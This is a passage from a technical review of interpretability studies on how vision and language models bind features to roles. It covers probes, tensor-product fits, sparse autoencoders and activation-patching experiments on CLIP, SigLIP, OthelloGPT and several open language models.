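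Uselis and colleagues also used the object vectors to edit scenes. They subtracted one object's vector from the scene vector, added another's, and looked for the nearest vector of a real scene. With CLEVR images, this found the intended scene essentially every time when the two original objects differed in both colour and shape. For scenes such as a red cube with a red sphere, the success rate fell to 38 per cent. A shared colour would make no difference if scene vectors were exact sums of object vectors, so the sums must be approximate. They suggest that objects with a common property interfere with each other.

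To find out whether CLIP builds its object vectors by a rule or has learned each one separately, Uselis and colleagues repeated their test, this time using small neural networks to predict CLIP's vectors for scenes made of unseen objects. From the predicted image vectors, a probe recognised the concepts 97 per cent of the time but the objects only 17 per cent of the time. For captions, the figures were 100 and 21 per cent. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

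Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's way of combining concepts is close to memorisation, and they think this explains the failure to match images with captions. Two encoders that follow the same simple rule will produce matching embeddings for a new object, but this is not guaranteed if each encoder learns objects one by one. The 1.29 per cent that Koishigarina and colleagues found for new coloured shapes fits this account. But the image collections contain only 24 or 96 different objects, and the encoders trained from scratch in the previous section needed about 200 before they could recognise new ones. CLIP might follow a regular rule that is too complicated to infer from so few examples.

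### When averaging drowns the signal

A pooled vector can fail in practice even when its code depends on the pairing. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) placed one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target was a circle or a triangle in one of three colours, and a probe had to predict both its colour and shape. The vectors came from SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP.

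Each test image had altered versions in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. The number of objects with each colour and each shape stayed the same, so no fixed readout of an exact counting sum could get both the original and an altered version right. Probes on SigLIP's summary vector and on the average of its patch vectors got both right 3.2 and 3.5 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 2.8 per cent for random guessing. The probes were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone.

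An attention probe got both images right 93.5 per cent of the time. It computes a weighted average of the same patch vectors, but learns to put most of the weight on the target without being given the target's location. SigLIP had therefore encoded the pairing, and the failure arose at the pooling step.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the average was order-free. The target was 14 pixels wide and SigLIP divides the image into 729 patches of that width, so the target touched at most four of them, or about half a per cent of the average. By Michalkiewicz and colleagues' measure, the pooled vectors varied 7 to 15 times as much when only the other objects changed as when the target changed. The average may have contained a trace of the pairing that was too faint for a small probe to find amid this irrelevant variation.

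The same difference appeared with photographs, though all the scores were much lower. The probes answered two questions about each picture, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one. With pooled vectors, they got both right about 4 per cent of the time, barely above the 2.3 per cent from the questions alone. When the question directed the attention, they reached 17 per cent. Even a probe given the relevant animal's location reached only 33 per cent, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

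Averaging also causes losses on the text side. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) searched 1,000 rendered scenes for the one that matched a description of several objects. In 23 per cent of searches, CLIP's vector for the full description ranked the right image in the top ten. When they instead encoded each object separately, with phrases such as "large red rubber sphere", and averaged the vectors, the success rate fell to 9.4 per cent, although the vectors worked almost perfectly for single objects.

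Each of those vectors stood for a whole object, so their average could still distinguish a red sphere and a blue cube from a blue sphere and a red cube. The drop shows that the average of several phrases matches CLIP's image vectors poorly, but not that the average has lost the pairing.

### Where the linear readout matters

Image search is the main practical case in which a linear readout limits what information a system can use. A search system computes its image vectors in advance and ranks the images by the inner product of each vector with the query vector, which for a given query is a weighted sum of the image vector's coordinates. The system therefore can't use binding information that only a deep probe can extract, or linearly readable information in a direction that the query vector doesn't use. The matrix of Koishigarina and colleagues can help with the second problem, and it can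 be applied to queries alone, so the stored image vectors don't have to change.

A system could also make a quick first selection and then compare the best candidates object by object. Prakash and colleagues used a method of this kind to raise the share of searches with the right image in the top ten from 23 to 68 per cent. But they built the vectors for each candidate's objects from written annotations of the scene, so the improvement doesn't show that CLIP's image vectors contained the necessary detail.

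Models that answer questions about images usually receive all the spatial tokens and process them through many nonlinear layers, so they are not limited to a single vector or a linear readout. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such models still attached features to the wrong objects, and did so more often as more objects shared features. They also caution that a probe measures what can be decoded from a representation, which may be more than the model uses.

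## Sentence structure in the activations of language models

A language model may have one vector for a whole sentence, though it doesn't need one. The full stop is the first token that can attend to every word of its sentence, and earlier studies had found information about the preceding text in models' vectors for punctuation marks. McCoy and colleagues tested how much of a sentence they could recover from the full stop's vector. If that vector were a sum of role-independent features, it would be the same for "The captain helped the baker." and "The baker helped the captain."

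### Reading a sentence from its full stop

McCoy and colleagues ran the experiment on seven models with public weights: GPT-2-XL, Pythia, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. They recorded the full stop's vector at five depths in each model, from the first layer to the last. For each depth, they trained a new decoder, a six-layer transformer, to write out the sentence from that vector alone. They counted an answer as correct only if every word was right and in the right place.

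The simplest sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet." The subject and object could be any of 80 occupations, and the verb any of 16 that make sense either way round. The decoders reproduced these sentences perfectly for all seven models at all five depths. With an order-free code, the decoders would have had to guess which noun came first and would have got about half the sentences wrong. So the full stop's vector distinguishes the spy helping the poet from the poet helping the spy, even after one layer. One layer is enough because these models receive position information.

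The decoders did worse on longer inputs, but they typically reproduced more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50 per cent of sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." These scores are also far above what is possible without information about word order. A decoder using an order-free code could correctly reproduce at most one in six lists of three different nouns, and one in 120 lists of five. The four nouns in the sentence about the runner have 24 possible arrangements, and since the sentences were randomly generated, knowledge of the world would help little in choosing between them.

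### Word order rather than grammar

To find out how the full stops store this information, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to the vectors, as they had for the small networks that handled letters. They then gave the fitted vectors to the decoders. For lists, fitted vectors with roles that count a word's position from both ends worked about as well as the real vectors. Those with roles defined by the preceding word did much worse, although there are 301 such roles and only 12 positions.

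A formula with the roles of subject, verb and object worked perfectly for the simple sentences. But in that template the subject is always the second word from the start and the fourth from the end, so the result doesn't show that the models encode its grammatical role rather than its position.

The complex sentences include passives and relative clauses, which separate the two. On these sentences, roles based on position did substantially better than roles based on a word's place in the parse tree. This may have been because the decoders had to write the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out a parse instead. Positions still gave the best fit. They concluded that full stops mainly record the order of the words, and that the decoders learned to do the parsing themselves. If so, the vector for "The baker was helped by the captain." contains enough information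 to determine who helped whom, but a readout has to work it out from the positions of words like "was" and "by".

The decoders did better with the fitted formula's vectors than with the model's own. Those for the middle layer of GPT-OSS were trained only on the model's vectors, but they reproduced 96 per cent of the complex sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors are noisy versions of a regular code, which the formula reproduces without the noise. They see this as support for Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbolic systems without exactly implementing them. This view lies between Fodor and Pylyshyn's position and that of people who would do without symbols altogether.

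That plausibly explains why the formula's vectors are easier to read. But the formula is given the correct sentence, so it may also restore details that the real vector has lost. So the 96 per cent is not an estimate of how often GPT-OSS's full stops contain the whole sentence.

### Subjects and objects from one formula

Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to models' vectors for sentences like "the captain will help the baker", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They studied the full stop's vector in the last layer of three language models, and the sentence vectors of three embedding models. The formula adds up one term for each of a sentence's three word–role pairs. On new sentences, it explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variance in the embedding models' vectors, but only 64 to 74 per cent in the language models' vectors. They suggest that the fit is worse for the language models because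 these models were not trained to represent sentences in the full stop's vector.

These percentages don't measure how much of the fit depends on roles. If each noun's vector changes only a little between subject and object, an order-free sum might explain nearly as much variance. Zhang and McCoy's analogy test has the same weakness. They took the vector for one sentence, changed its subject by adding the difference between two other sentences' vectors, and checked whether the result was closest to the intended sentence's vector. With an exactly order-free code, the intended sentence and its reverse would be equally similar to the result. The code would still get a perfect score, because the ranking counts only sentences with a strictly higher similarity.

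Their probes are much better evidence. Most researchers train one probe to identify the subject and another to identify the object, but Zhang and McCoy derived both from the fitted formula. They first approximately reversed the linear transformation to recover the tensor product from the model's vector. They then multiplied the result by the unbinding vector for "subject" to estimate the filler's vector, and compared this estimate with the formula's vector for every noun. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix that works as an ordinary linear probe. Using the unbinding vector for "object" instead gives the other probe.

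The table gives the percentage of new sentences in which each probe named the right noun.

| Embedding model | Subject, trained probe | Subject, derived probe | Object, trained probe | Object, derived probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3 | 89.6 | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 |

A probe on an order-free code could correctly name the subject in only about 51 per cent of random sentences on average (slightly more than half, because a few sentences have the same noun in both roles). Every score in the table is far above that. The derived probes largely matched the trained ones for the three language models too.

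### A feature dictionary that includes roles

A sparse autoencoder calculates a strength for each feature in its dictionary, then reconstructs the activation vector as a sum of feature vectors weighted by those strengths. Zhang and McCoy derived dictionaries directly from their fitted formulas, with one feature for each word–role pair. There are 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, so each dictionary has 159 features. "The captain will help the baker" contains captain-subject and baker-object, while "The baker will help the captain" contains baker-subject and captain-object.

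They compared these dictionaries with sparse autoencoders trained in the usual way, without labels. One measure was the share of variance that the reconstruction preserves. The other, which they call quality, is the probability that a feature is stronger in a random sentence that contains its pair than in a random sentence that doesn't, so chance is 50 per cent. All figures below are percentages.

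| Model | Variance explained by the formula | Variance, derived dictionary | Quality, derived dictionary | Variance, trained dictionary | Quality, trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 94 | 93 | 99.8 | 98 | 72.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92 | 97 | 100.0 | 99 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90 | 92 | 99.5 | 98 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 99 | 94.9 | 97 | 94.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 64 | 98 | 99.3 | 98 | 94.0 |
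| GPT-OSS-20B | 74 | 98 | 99.9 | 99 | 97.9 |

A dictionary can reconstruct 98 per cent of the variance in OLMo 2's vectors, even though the formula it comes from explains only 64 per cent. The formula predicts the vector from three words, whereas the dictionary receives the vector itself and can adjust the strength of each of its 159 features to fit it. The dictionary's higher score therefore doesn't mean that the three words account for nearly everything in the vector.

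The quality scores are weak evidence that the derived dictionaries distinguish subjects from objects, because a dictionary that ignored roles would score almost as well. Among the sentences where the captain isn't the subject, only one in 77 has a captain as the object, and the rest have no captain. If the captain-subject feature responded equally to captains in either role, it would therefore have a quality of about 99.4 per cent, which is higher than the score for OLMo 2.

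The probes are the evidence that these dictionaries contain role assignments. Apart from scaling, the captain-subject feature is the weighted sum of coordinates that the derived subject probe uses to score "captain". The strongest subject feature should therefore identify the subject about as often as the probe does, which is 90 per cent of the time for ModernBERT and almost always for the other two embedding models.

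This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and McCoy's statement that the linear representation hypothesis "cannot explain" how one activation stores content together with position. Their formal version of the hypothesis allows captain-subject to be a concept, and they have built dictionaries that include it. They object that ordinary language would need too many such concepts. That may be a good reason to doubt that models work this way, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis can't accommodate roles.

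On the sentences in this experiment, the formula is no more restrictive than a list of separate pair features. With 82 words, three roles, word vectors of at least 128 entries and role vectors of four, the formula can give every pair an unrelated vector. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that the pairs have anything in common.

Zhang and McCoy also cite small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of numbers. For one of these, a trained linear probe identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time, yet the network's decoder reversed more than 99.9 per cent of lists correctly when given the formula's vectors. This result counts against the expectation that a linear readout will recover every feature, but not against sums of pair features, because the formula's vector is still a sum with one term per pair.

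### Probes for a board game

A control experiment with a different transformer shows how easily a tensor product can fit features that have nothing in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, which was trained on 20 million lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The lists don't describe the board, but linear probes can decode from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, occupied by the player whose turn it is, or occupied by the opponent. Here the squares are the roles, and their three possible contents are the fillers. A role-independent sum would give only the number of squares with each content.

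The linear probes use a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and content. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector for each square and one for each content. It also learns a linear map that turns the model's activation into a matrix B, and scores a combination as rᵀBf, where r is the square's vector and f is the content's. With square vectors of 52 entries and content vectors of two, it matched the linear probes' 99 per cent accuracy with 58 per cent as many parameters. When they compressed the linear probes to the same size by a standard method that does not use the division into squares and contents, accuracy fell to 85 per cent.

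A tensor product probe can be small and accurate even if the features it reads are unrelated, so this result doesn't show that OthelloGPT represents the board by combining squares with contents. They also replaced the model's activations with an artificial code that gave each of the 192 combinations a random vector and added up the 64 that applied. Their probe was 99 per cent accurate on that code too.

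The vectors the probe learned for the squares are more informative than its accuracy. In OthelloGPT, squares that are close together on the board tend to have similar vectors, and the distances between squares along rows and columns explain 54 per cent of the variation in similarity. They explain 24 per cent for the random code, presumably because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents in real games. So OthelloGPT's features have relations that a list of random vectors lacks, but Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the model itself represents the board with tensor products.

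### Pairs that the formula has never seen

McCoy and colleagues tested whether language models store word–role pairs as separate atoms by repeating the missing-pairs test they had used on the letter networks. They fitted the formula to full stops after lists of five nouns, but left out all lists with certain nouns in certain positions. For example, the lists used for fitting might include "pepper" in every position except third. They then tested the formula on lists that contained the missing pairs. A random guess at the order of five words would be right once in 120 tries.

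At first, the decoders never recovered a list with five unfamiliar pairs. The formula's word vectors had 300 entries for 300 nouns, enough to treat every pair separately, and the formula seems to have done so. McCoy and colleagues then added the penalty on extra dimensions that they had used for the letter networks. This raised accuracy from 0 to between 86 and 90 per cent in their trials on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

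They had used these trials to choose the strength of the penalty, so the figures may be slightly too high. But the results for the middle layers of all seven models were also well above chance on a separate set of missing pairs. The same was true of sentences with two clauses, such as "the captain helped the baker, and the spy helped the poet". In some models, the vectors from the first layer did no better than chance.

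The penalty is unlikely to have created the regularity, because it didn't help the formula predict the artificial code of unrelated pair vectors in the earlier control. The result is therefore the strongest evidence against separate atoms, and much stronger than a good fit to the pairs the formula was fitted to.

They ran the same test on GPT-OSS on six tasks, this time giving the formula's vectors back to GPT-OSS itself. With two unfamiliar pairs, it got 94 per cent of logic problems right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was almost always right when predicting the output of computer code and when rewriting sentences as passives, questions or present-tense statements. In arithmetic it was right only 43 per cent of the time, so that task provides no evidence of a systematic code.

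Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects when they fitted the embedding models. On sentences with the withheld noun-role pairs, the variance explained fell only from 96.8 to 95.9 per cent for ModernBERT, from 98.8 to 96.0 for EmbeddingGemma and from 96.2 to 93.5 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This shows that a noun's vector in one role predicts its vector in the other well. It doesn't show that the formula predicted the role-dependent part, because the part shared between roles could account for most of the variance. The shared part wouldn't have been enough in the full-stop test, where the decoder had to put every word in the correct position.

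Their test on the recurrent networks has another weakness. They withheld one number for each position in a list of six, and the decoders were right on 94 per cent of lists with at least one withheld number-position pair. If the lists were otherwise random, nearly nine in ten of these contained only one such pair. By McCoy and colleagues' standard, those lists can't count as evidence against separate atoms, because a single unfamiliar number can be assigned to the only position left.

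The idea of an atom is also ambiguous. The tests show that captain-subject shares something with captain-object and with baker-subject, but not that a model constructs captain-subject from a general rule each time it reads about a captain. The missing pairs were new to the formula, but the language models were probably trained on most of them and could have learned each one as a separate vector that happens to fit the pattern.

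McCoy and colleagues illustrate this possibility with word2vec, an early method that stores an independent vector for each word. Nothing in its design connects "queen" with "king", but training can still give the two vectors the same relation as "woman" and "man". If the training text had never mentioned queens, however, the vector for "queen" wouldn't fit the pattern. Something similar might explain why networks with systematic codes can fail on new combinations. In one experiment they cite, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

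### What a new decoder can't show

Except for the tests in which GPT-OSS itself used the formula's vectors, all these results about language models depend on readouts that researchers trained or derived. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a newly trained decoder shows what information is present in a vector, but not whether the language model uses it. Their decoders each learned from at least 80,000 examples, and could have learned to rely on differences between vectors that no part of the model responds to. The model also needs the full stop less than the decoders did, because later tokens can attend directly to the words of the sentence.

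The difference between presence and use is especially clear in the last layer of a transformer. Later tokens attend to vectors from earlier layers but never to those from the last one, so the full stop's final vector is used only to predict the next token. Zhang and McCoy's probes can find the subject and object in that vector, but the model can't use it two sentences later to determine who helped whom.

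## Interventions on how language models link entities

A probe can find the subject of a sentence in a vector even if the model never uses that information. Suppose two coordinates both record whether the cats are doing the chasing, and the rest of the network depends only on the first. A probe could learn to read either coordinate and would be right every time, but only changing the first would affect the network's answers. Researchers therefore use interventions to test which information a model uses. They alter some of its activations partway through the computation, let the rest run as usual, and check whether the answer changes as their account of the code predicts.

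### Running GPT-OSS on a formula's vectors

McCoy and colleagues fitted one formula per layer to GPT-OSS's activations on the six tasks from the previous section, which cover arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They then replaced the vectors of every input token that varied between problems with the formulas' vectors, in all layers at once. GPT-OSS wrote its answer from these vectors and its own vectors for the fixed instructions.

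In a causal model, the vector at a word can contain information about that word and all earlier ones, so a hypothesis about roles also has to specify which of them the vector encodes. The table shows what each of the five hypotheses predicts for the vector at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet".

| Hypothesis | Contents of the vector at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Order-free | "The", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
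| Own position | "Helped" as the third word |
| All positions | "The" as the first word, "spy" as the second, "helped" as the third |
| Own task role | "Helped" as the verb |
| All task roles | "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject, "helped" as the verb |

The formula with all task roles did better than the order-free formula and the other three on all six tasks. With its vectors, GPT-OSS's accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below normal, with the largest gap in arithmetic. On the logic problems, this formula had fewer roles than the one with all positions (1,772 against 1,956), so its advantage there can't come from having more parameters.

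The order-free formula scores lower even though it gives different vectors to two sentences that differ only in word order. At "helped", it gives "The spy helped the poet" a vector containing "spy" and "The poet helped the spy" a vector containing "poet", so the vectors taken together still reveal the order of the words. GPT-OSS apparently can't make full use of order in that form.

A replacement might also succeed because the formula's vectors supply information that the real ones lack. McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser for each task, so the formula starts from a correct analysis of the input, which GPT-OSS would normally have to compute.

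### Moving a word to another role

Editing the real activations is a stricter test, because most of each vector stays as GPT-OSS computed it. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues take the vectors that should contain "clever", subtract the formula's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective, and add its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Edits that moved an adjective between subject and object worked 98 per cent of the time when the task was to put sentences in the present tense. If "clever" contributed the same vector in both roles, the two formula vectors would cancel and the edit would do nothing.

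McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, and the edits succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression worked 97.8 per cent of the time, and moving a letter from one list to another in a program worked 95 per cent of the time. Other edits kept the role and changed the filler. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

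An edit that seems to change a word's grammatical role might only change its position. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth, and from the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move also takes "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but it starts out describing the object and ends up in a phrase that modifies the object. If the edits changed only positions, each sentence's edit would work on the other sentence. For sentences like these in the present-tense task, the matching edit always worked and the other sentence's edit never did.

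The contrast was weaker for sentences with relative clauses. In the least clear case, the mismatched edits worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 98 and 100 per cent for the matching ones, so position probably also contributes. Still, grammar matters more here than it did for the full stops in the previous section, which mainly recorded word order.

Most of these edits changed the vectors of many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the target word's vectors, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and to spread information about structure over other tokens. A researcher who edited a single token and saw little effect could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using roles.

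### Patching with a formula

Researchers more often take the replacement activation from another run of the model, which is called activation patching. Zhang and McCoy gave three language models texts such as "the actor will see the student", followed by an unfinished passive sentence that called for "actor". They ran each model on the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor", copied one vector from that run into the first, and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". To change the answer, the copy had to go to the subject's token in early layers and to the final token in late layers, so the models must have moved the information from one to the other.

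They also built the patches without the second run, by taking the vector from the first run and adding the difference the formula gives between "linguist" and "actor" as subject. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.9998 for OLMo 2, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS.

The match is very close, but it isn't evidence about roles. The two texts differ in only one noun, so their vectors would also differ by linguist − actor under an order-free sum. A better test would patch the vector at the full stop of "the actor will see the student" with the one at the full stop of "the student will see the actor". Under an order-free sum, those two vectors would be identical, so the patch wouldn't change the answer.

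### From binding identifiers to positions in a list

In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", each name and each food has its own vector. To answer who loves pie, a model must get from the vector for "pie" to the vector for "Ann". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) traces research on this step to Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who in 2023 described binding identifiers that link an entity's vector to its attribute's vector by marking both with the same identifier. In 2024 Dai and colleagues identified an ordering identifier, which records where an entity comes in the text, and found that changing it changed which attribute the model linked to which entity.

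Feng and Steinhardt used texts with only two or three pairs, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out. With more pairs, they argue, a model needs more than position. They distinguish three ways of answering "Who loves pie?" in the example about Pete and Ann:

- With the positional mechanism, the model finds that "pie" is in the second clause and retrieves the person from that clause.
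- With the lexical mechanism, it uses "pie" itself to look for a person whose vector contains a link to pie.
- With the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to "Ann", which an earlier step obtained with the help of "pie".

A causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. "Ann" comes before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, and the lexical mechanism can't answer this question. That mechanism can answer "What does Ann love?", because the vector at "pie" can contain information about Ann.

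### Telling the three mechanisms apart

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

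They copied the vector of the final token from the second run into the first, at a layer where the model had gathered the information it needed to find the answer but hadn't yet retrieved the answer. If that vector contains the position "clause 2", the model should answer "jam", which is in the second clause of the first text. If it contains "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie", and if it contains no relevant information, the answer should remain "tea".

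The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already contain it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word that doesn't occur in the first text. The model did not output "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The vector from the earlier layer must have contained a pointer, which works only if the first text contains a matching word.

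The experiments showed a similar mixture of mechanisms in all nine models tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. Only two of the models were tested on all ten kinds of text, and the other seven were tested on two.

Position almost completely determined the answer when the copied vector referred to the first or last group in a list of 20. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the vector referred to, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered more when the answer came last, as the causal mask would suggest.

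Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that scores each of the 20 candidate answers. The positional part is a bell curve that is centred on the copied position and is wider when that position is in the middle. Each of the other two mechanisms adds to the score of one candidate. For the smallest Gemma model and one kind of text, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer came in its group. Always choosing the candidate at the copied position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every candidate the same probability.

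The reported 95 per cent agreement is between the formula's probabilities and the model's, with the model's averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of positions. The formula could match these averages well and still be wrong about many individual texts, so the figure doesn't mean that it predicts 95 per cent of answers.

### When the links become unreliable

Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the texts by putting irrelevant sentences between the groups. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same at first, even when the texts were ten times as long. With more padding, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional signal less precise. At 10,000 tokens of padding, there was almost no positional information for groups in the first half of the text, except for the very first group. The researchers suggest that this might explain why language models often overlook facts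 in the middle of long texts.

The vectors contain information about which items belong together, but these errors occur because that information is too imprecise to distinguish one group from its neighbours. This cause is different from the collision in the permutation argument, since a model whose code distinguishes every arrangement can still link Pete to the wrong food.

### A grid of entities and relations

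When a text gives several facts about each person, a single list position isn't enough to identify a fact. Dai and colleagues studied texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave each city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, both in order of introduction. Phoenix is then (1, 1), Perm (1, 2), Austin (2, 1) and Berlin (2, 2).

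A linear regression could predict both numbers almost perfectly from the cities' vectors in a middle layer of Llama 3 and Qwen3 (8 billion parameters each). When projected onto the two most useful directions, the vectors formed a rough grid with one cell for each pair of numbers.

To test whether the models used the grid, Dai and colleagues asked for Berlin indirectly, with a question of the form "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" They gradually moved Berlin's vector across the grid and recorded the model's score for "Berlin". The score was highest when the vector was in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Large changes along the grid's directions also made the models less accurate, while changes along random directions had little effect. But the random changes are a weak control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will usually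 miss anything the model relies on.

Changing the question's vectors gave more specific results. If the question gives Phoenix as the example for Sean, the answer for Jose is Austin. Moving Phoenix's vector one step along the relation direction should make the model treat the example as a place of residence, and so favour Berlin. Such edits consistently lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one. Random damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

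The relation number reflects more than word order. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the later people in each text, a regression fitted to the shuffled texts still explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the original numbers. Attributes with similar relations, such as hating one job and disliking another, also had similar projections, so the grid seems to reflect some of the relations' meaning.

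If the grid were exact, each city's vector would be the sum of a vector for the city, one for the person's number and one for the relation's number. Swapping Perm and Berlin would then not change the sum of all four cities' vectors, so the grid can record who lives where only because each city's vector stays separate. Neighbouring numbers also have nearby grid positions, and a positional code with the same property might explain why errors in long lists tend to fall on nearby groups.

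### Separating a family's structure from its names

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether models represent relations separately from the names of the people involved. They recombined vectors from different texts in 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The texts covered 14 kinds of relation, including family trees, comparisons of age and interactions in biological networks. The larger models could usually infer unstated relations, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

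Qin and colleagues ran an experiment with two texts. In the first, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The second has the same structure, with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth, in all layers, with those from the first mention of Eve. If Eve's vectors contained the fact that her mother is Daisy, the model might then have named Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice.

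The model also named Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the vectors for the second sentence still came from Beth. The two mentions of Beth must therefore have shared something besides her name. Qin and colleagues call this shared element a symbol, an abstract marker for a person's place in the structure. On their account, replacing the vectors attached Eve's name to the marker for the middle person, and the model then used that marker to find both her mother and her daughter.

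The absence of Daisy from the answers is weaker evidence than the presence of Alice and Carol. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a pointer to a word missing from the text had no effect, and Daisy doesn't appear in the first text. So Eve's vectors could have contained a pointer to Daisy that the model couldn't use.

It's also unclear how abstract the marker is. The middle person in the family is always the second person introduced in these texts, so the marker could be a number like the one for entities in Dai and colleagues' grid. Qin and colleagues did rule out a simpler explanation based on token positions. In one test, they swapped the vectors of Alice and Beth after the model had processed the text, so that each set of vectors had the other's position. In another, they added spaces before the text to give each name the other's original token position. The answers hardly changed in either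 test, so the marker of a person's role seems to be part of the vectors themselves.

### A swap that leaves the sum unchanged

Qin and colleagues next tested whether a vector is the sum of a name vector and a role vector. They used one text with Daisy as the grandmother and another with her as the granddaughter. If so, subtracting Daisy's vectors in the first text from her vectors in the second should cancel the name and leave the difference between the roles. They added this difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. In most models and kinds of text, the answers changed as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles.

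With the values from earlier in the report, the cats in "cats chase dogs" have the vector cat + agent = (4, 1, 0) and the dogs have dog + patient = (0, 3, 1). The difference patient − agent is (−3, 1, 1). Adding it to the cats' vector gives (1, 2, 1), which is cat + patient. Subtracting it from the dogs' vector gives (3, 2, 0), which is dog + agent. The animals have exchanged roles, but the sum of the two vectors is (4, 4, 1) both before and after.

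The edit to the language models also leaves the sum over the tokens unchanged in every layer, because it adds a vector at one token and subtracts it at another. The answers still change, and no function of that sum could give both sets of answers. This shows directly that these models don't depend on a single role-independent sum.

The result also supports part of the account that the permutation argument attacks. A name seems to add roughly the same component to a token's vector whatever its role, and a role seems to add roughly the same component whatever the name. The models can still link each name to its role because they keep a separate vector for each token. An interpretability researcher could therefore correctly identify a single direction for "Alice" in these models, but that wouldn't show that the models fail to represent whose daughter she is.

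### Combining facts and planting false ones

The family trees also show when the models combine facts. Qin and colleagues prepared a second text in which Beth was Alice's mother instead of her daughter, and Carol was still Beth's daughter. They copied the vectors for the final relation and for Carol from this text into the original one. If Carol's vectors recorded her place in the whole family, the models should treat her as Alice's sister. They mostly treated her as Alice's granddaughter, so they seem to store the two links separately and combine them when a question requires it. Some answers, mainly in family trees, did shift towards those implied by the second text.

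To combine links, a model has to get from a name to a marker and from a marker back to a name. Qin and colleagues found that the models could still answer when information about names was present only in the keys of the earlier layers, which attention searches, and the values of the later layers, which attention returns, but not when the arrangement was reversed. This fits a process in which the model first uses a name to find a marker and later uses a marker to find a name.

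They then narrowed the information about names to a small set of keys and values, and edited only the values that led from Alice's marker to her name. After the edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, which is a contradiction. The model seems to use different stored information for a question and its inverse, so damage to one link can leave the other intact.

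### Templates and open models

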